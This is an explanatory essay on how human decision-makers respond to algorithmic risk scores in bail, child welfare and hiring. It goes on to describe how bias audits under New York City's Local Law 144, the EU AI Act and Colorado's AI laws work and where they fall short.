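Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied real decisions by Kentucky judges about whether defendants must pay money bail to stay out of jail before trial. Judges already received a rating of low, moderate or high risk for each defendant, based on a score from 12 questions on topics such as past convictions and missed court dates. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants, but gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

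This allowed Albright to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk prediction. Using 142,089 cases, she compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones. The recommendation raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among White defendants but 9.4 points among Black defendants.

Before the law, 31.2% of White and 29.8% of Black defendants avoided money bail, a gap of 1.4 points. After the law, the gap grew to 9.3 points. If judges had followed the recommendations in every case, it would still have grown, to 3.3 points, because more Black defendants had high scores.

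Most of the difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges, with those who saw more Black defendants responding less to the recommendations. This can produce a gap even if each judge treats Black and White defendants alike. In an invented example, one judge sees 90 White and 10 Black defendants, and another sees 50 of each. Both let 30% of each group avoid money bail. After a new recommendation, the first judge raises this to 60% and the second changes nothing. Across both judges, 49% of White defendants now avoid money bail, but only 35% of Black defendants do.

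When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently, the racial difference in the effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. She suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that if a released defendant commits a crime, part of the blame may fall on the legislature. Judges in more racially mixed counties may have expected less protection.

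*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports that Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies also departed systematically from the recommendations. An earlier summary of that research, in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), describes racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it.

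### When people follow a score

The table compares racial gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means that Black people, or non-White people in the hiring experiment, had worse outcomes. Being investigated counts as a bad outcome.

| | Decisions without recommendations | Recommendations alone | Decisions with recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, corrected data | 7.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
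| Kentucky bail | 1.4 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| Hiring experiment, severe bias towards White applicants | −1 | 100 | 40 |

An audit of the recommendations alone would have raised more concern about Allegheny County than about Kentucky, but the gap in decisions grew in Kentucky and shrank slightly in Allegheny County. A gap in a model's output is therefore not enough to predict even whether the gap in decisions will widen or narrow. The answer also depends on what the decisions are compared with. In the hiring experiment, participants' choices were less biased than the recommendations but much more biased than the choices people made without them.

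It seems to matter whether people have other information and use it. Allegheny caseworkers knew the allegation and had formed a view before they saw the score, while the hiring participants saw the advice beside four similar résumés. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a period when a technical fault gave Allegheny workers some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow those scores, which suggests they checked them against what they knew. The study did not find that workers' willingness to follow the tool differed by race in a way that would have added to past injustice.

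The form of the advice also affects decisions. Kentucky judges changed their decisions when the law added a recommendation to a risk rating they already had. In Allegheny County, the narrowing occurred mostly among the high scores that usually triggered an investigation by default. Such a default can reduce unequal treatment of people with the same score, but it also gives any bias in the score more influence over the decision.

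Finally, people differ in how they respond to scores. Among 29 Allegheny workers whom Rittenhouse and colleagues followed, racial gaps varied less from worker to worker after the tool was introduced, whereas in Kentucky the judges' different responses created a gap. Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. A tool's effect could therefore change as experienced staff leave, even if its scores stay the same.

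## Bias audits required by law

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has calculated, within the past year, how it treats people of each sex and race. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. The audits usually measure what happened to real applicants, so they should not have to predict later results from an early test. However, the published figures often give little information about any particular employer.

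### Tools, auditors and data

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants, or employees up for promotion, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Software qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives the software's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% would therefore need an audit, but normally wouldn't if the weights were reversed.

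The law applies to early screening as well as final decisions. But it doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, according to the department's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. Vendors can arrange audits of their own tools, but the employer is responsible for making sure an audit has taken place.

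An audit normally uses historical data from the tool's actual use. The auditor may pool data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department lets auditors decide what counts as statistically significant and sets no standards for test data, but it forbids them from inferring an applicant's race or sex. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that auditors must also decide for themselves how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

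### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and compares it with the highest:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Here is an invented example for race.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
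|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 100 | 46 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Black | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines on hiring, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The ratio for Black applicants is below 0.8, but it would have been exactly 0.80 if the tool had selected two more of them. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't protect an employer from a lawsuit.

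A small group's ratio can easily fall below 0.8 by chance. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike and selects half of all applicants. In a group of 50, there is about a 6% chance that it selects fewer than 20, which would put the group's ratio below 0.8 when compared with a group selected at exactly 50%. If the tool selects only a tenth of applicants, the chance of a ratio below 0.8 is about 25%.

The city's own worked example has the same problem. Its only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. These 17 women make up less than 2% of the data, and an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that small, although the published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

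Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result. In the city's second example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio covers only people who applied. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would suit a job, but an advertising tool shows the vacancy to all of the men and only 20 of the women. Everyone who sees it applies, and the screening tool selects half of each group. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet the employer interviews 50 men and 10 women. The law doesn't require an audit of the advertising tool.

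The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group. In the invented lending example, it was 0.79 even though the true and false positive rates were the same across groups. A commenter on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's draft rules objected that an audit based only on impact ratios treats any difference between groups' scores as bias. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) adds that the audits don't test whether a tool works. Software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group.

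NYCLU also criticises the law for omitting age, disability and pregnancy. An auditor could follow the law and still miss a preference for younger applicants like the one that post-training strengthened in several language models.

When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers interview exactly the top half, so the required calculation can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. If two groups each have 100 applicants and 50 in each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them come from the first group, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, a ratio of 0.33.

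The ratio of pass rates can also look reassuring when a tool passes almost everyone. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.97, but people in the second group are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

The figures may also leave out what recruiters do with the tool's output. The rule lets an auditor count either the people who move forward or the people who get a certain classification from the tool. The second count excludes recruiters' overrides, which can narrow or widen a gap, as the child welfare and bail cases showed. An audit stays valid for a year even if the vendor changes the tool during that year.

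### How pooling can hide a disparity

Pooling data from several employers helps small employers because a larger number of applicants makes the audit results less noisy. But it can also hide a large disparity at one of them, as in this invented example.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer 2 | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.00 |
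| Pooled | 250 of 500 | 230 of 500 | 0.92 |

Both employers could publish the pooled ratio of 0.92. Even if that figure is accurate, it may not match the ratio at either employer, because they might use the same tool with different cut-offs or hire for different jobs. Pooling the pymetrics results across positions hid low ratios in the same way.

Pooling data across employers can also create a disparity that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects 80% of applicants from both groups and another selects 20% from both. If 90 people in group A apply to the first employer and 10 to the second, while 10 people in group B apply to the first and 90 to the second, the pooled selection rates are 74% for group A and 26% for group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.35.

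### What employers have published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search employers' websites as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with an audit report and 13 with the notice that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

We can't calculate from these figures how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such software, may have decided that its use falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Of 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and nobody outside those companies can easily check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law.

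Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

Employers have a reason to withhold bad audit results, because a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, which could be less than the cost of losing such a case. They can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but the incentives and the auditors' accounts make it likely that the published ratios are better than average.

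Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every report they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44, covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This share is much higher than the earlier nine in 386 partly because it counts audits rather than ratios, and an audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If low ratios occurred at the earlier rate and were scattered at random, more than a third of audits with 20 ratios would include at least one. The later collection was also much larger. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

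Some of the audits could not have measured bias. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one of them, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another, every group had the same selection rate. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate.

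The reports based on real applicants had problems too. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue posted reports with many identical figures. Pooling data across employers may explain this, but readers could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Some reports from 2024 appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports, even though the audits were annual.

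The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several cases these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are unclassified, and all of them might belong to the group in question, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

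selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

In the city's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the reported impact ratio was 0.84. The example also includes 250 unclassified people. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640, or 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.51. If it instead selected them all, Black applicants would have a higher selection rate than White applicants.

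Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unclassified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow this range by publishing the selection rate of the unclassified applicants, which the law doesn't require. Vendors have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from these audits. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

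### Enforcement in New York

The New York State Comptroller, who examines how public bodies perform, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached it. One test caller heard that they should complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI, conducts audits under the law.)

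The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies posted their results. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so they can't be used to estimate how many others should have published one and didn't.

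The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, so the reforms may do little about employers that publish nothing.

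Enforcement may become stricter for other reasons. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has taken a more aggressive approach across the department's work, with more staff and funding. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

Wright and colleagues still see some value in the law because it makes employers measure their tools for bias and consider whether they need them. One employer told the team that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination, because the people who make the decisions instead may be more biased. The law doesn't require employers to measure those people's bias, so applicants can't compare it with the software's. Even if they could, employers don't have to offer an alternative to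 the software.

### Duties by stage in Europe and Colorado

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit. It applies earlier in the lifecycle than New York's law. Under Article 10, developers must examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on what they find. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. The developers of the hospital health score would have had to write down that they were using cost as a measure of medical need, and a reviewer could have questioned that assumption.

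Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test a system before sale against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. Article 72 then requires them to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, which could reveal changes like those in Amsterdam's live pilot. But the Act doesn't prescribe a particular bias measure, so two developers could test similar systems and get results that can't be compared.

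None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Garrigues notes that these uses include employment and education. For AI built into regulated products, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. One aim of the postponement, according to Danish Standards in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

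Some of the Act's other rules already apply in December 2026, such as its ban on most software that infers workers' emotions, but they don't require developers to measure group disparities. The July regulation also added Article 4a, which covers the use of sensitive personal data for the bias checks in Article 10, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). This could help developers compare ethnic groups. Many New York audits were inconclusive because they lacked data on people's ethnicity.

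Colorado passed a law in 2024 that went further, but replaced it before it took effect. The law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required annual impact assessments. The state postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189.

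Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the annual assessments but keeps duties to inform people and retain records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

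| Law | Main duties relevant to bias | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Annual audit of selection or scoring rates, published by the employer | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Examine data for bias and correct it | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Test before sale | Postponed to the same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor performance after sale | Postponed to the same dates |
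| Colorado, 2024 law | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; annual impact assessments | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Inform people and keep records | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

### Should the law require early checks?

Requiring developers to check data and test a model before sale has practical advantages over auditing outcomes. Developers can count the people in each group, examine the labels or compare error rates at little cost, before the system has rejected anyone. A New York audit based on historical data counts applicants whom the tool has already turned down. A new product has no such history, and a small employer may never have enough applicants to measure a disparity reliably.

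Duties that apply early in the lifecycle also fall on developers, who are best placed to fix a fault. New York regulates employers, but most of them lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data. An employer that finds a low impact ratio can change its cut-off or stop using the tool, but only the developer can choose a better label or retrain the model.

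An early check may certify the wrong thing, as it would have done for Amsterdam's model and the gender-balanced photographs. The risk is greater when developers can choose their own measure, because they can try several and report the most flattering one. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that calls this "discrimination-hacking". Buyers might also take a certificate to mean that they don't need to test the system on their own applicants or patients.

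New York's experience weakens this objection as an argument for relying on outcome audits instead. The city's audits are supposed to measure real use, but employers have still published reassuring figures based on random scores, pooled data and incomplete records. The objection is a stronger argument against clearing a system on the basis of any single result. A regulator could require developers to record before sale which disparities they expect, by which measure and at which cut-off, and then compare those predictions with the data they collect under a duty like Article 72. A developer whose early tests repeatedly failed to predict later disparities would have to change the tests as well as the model.
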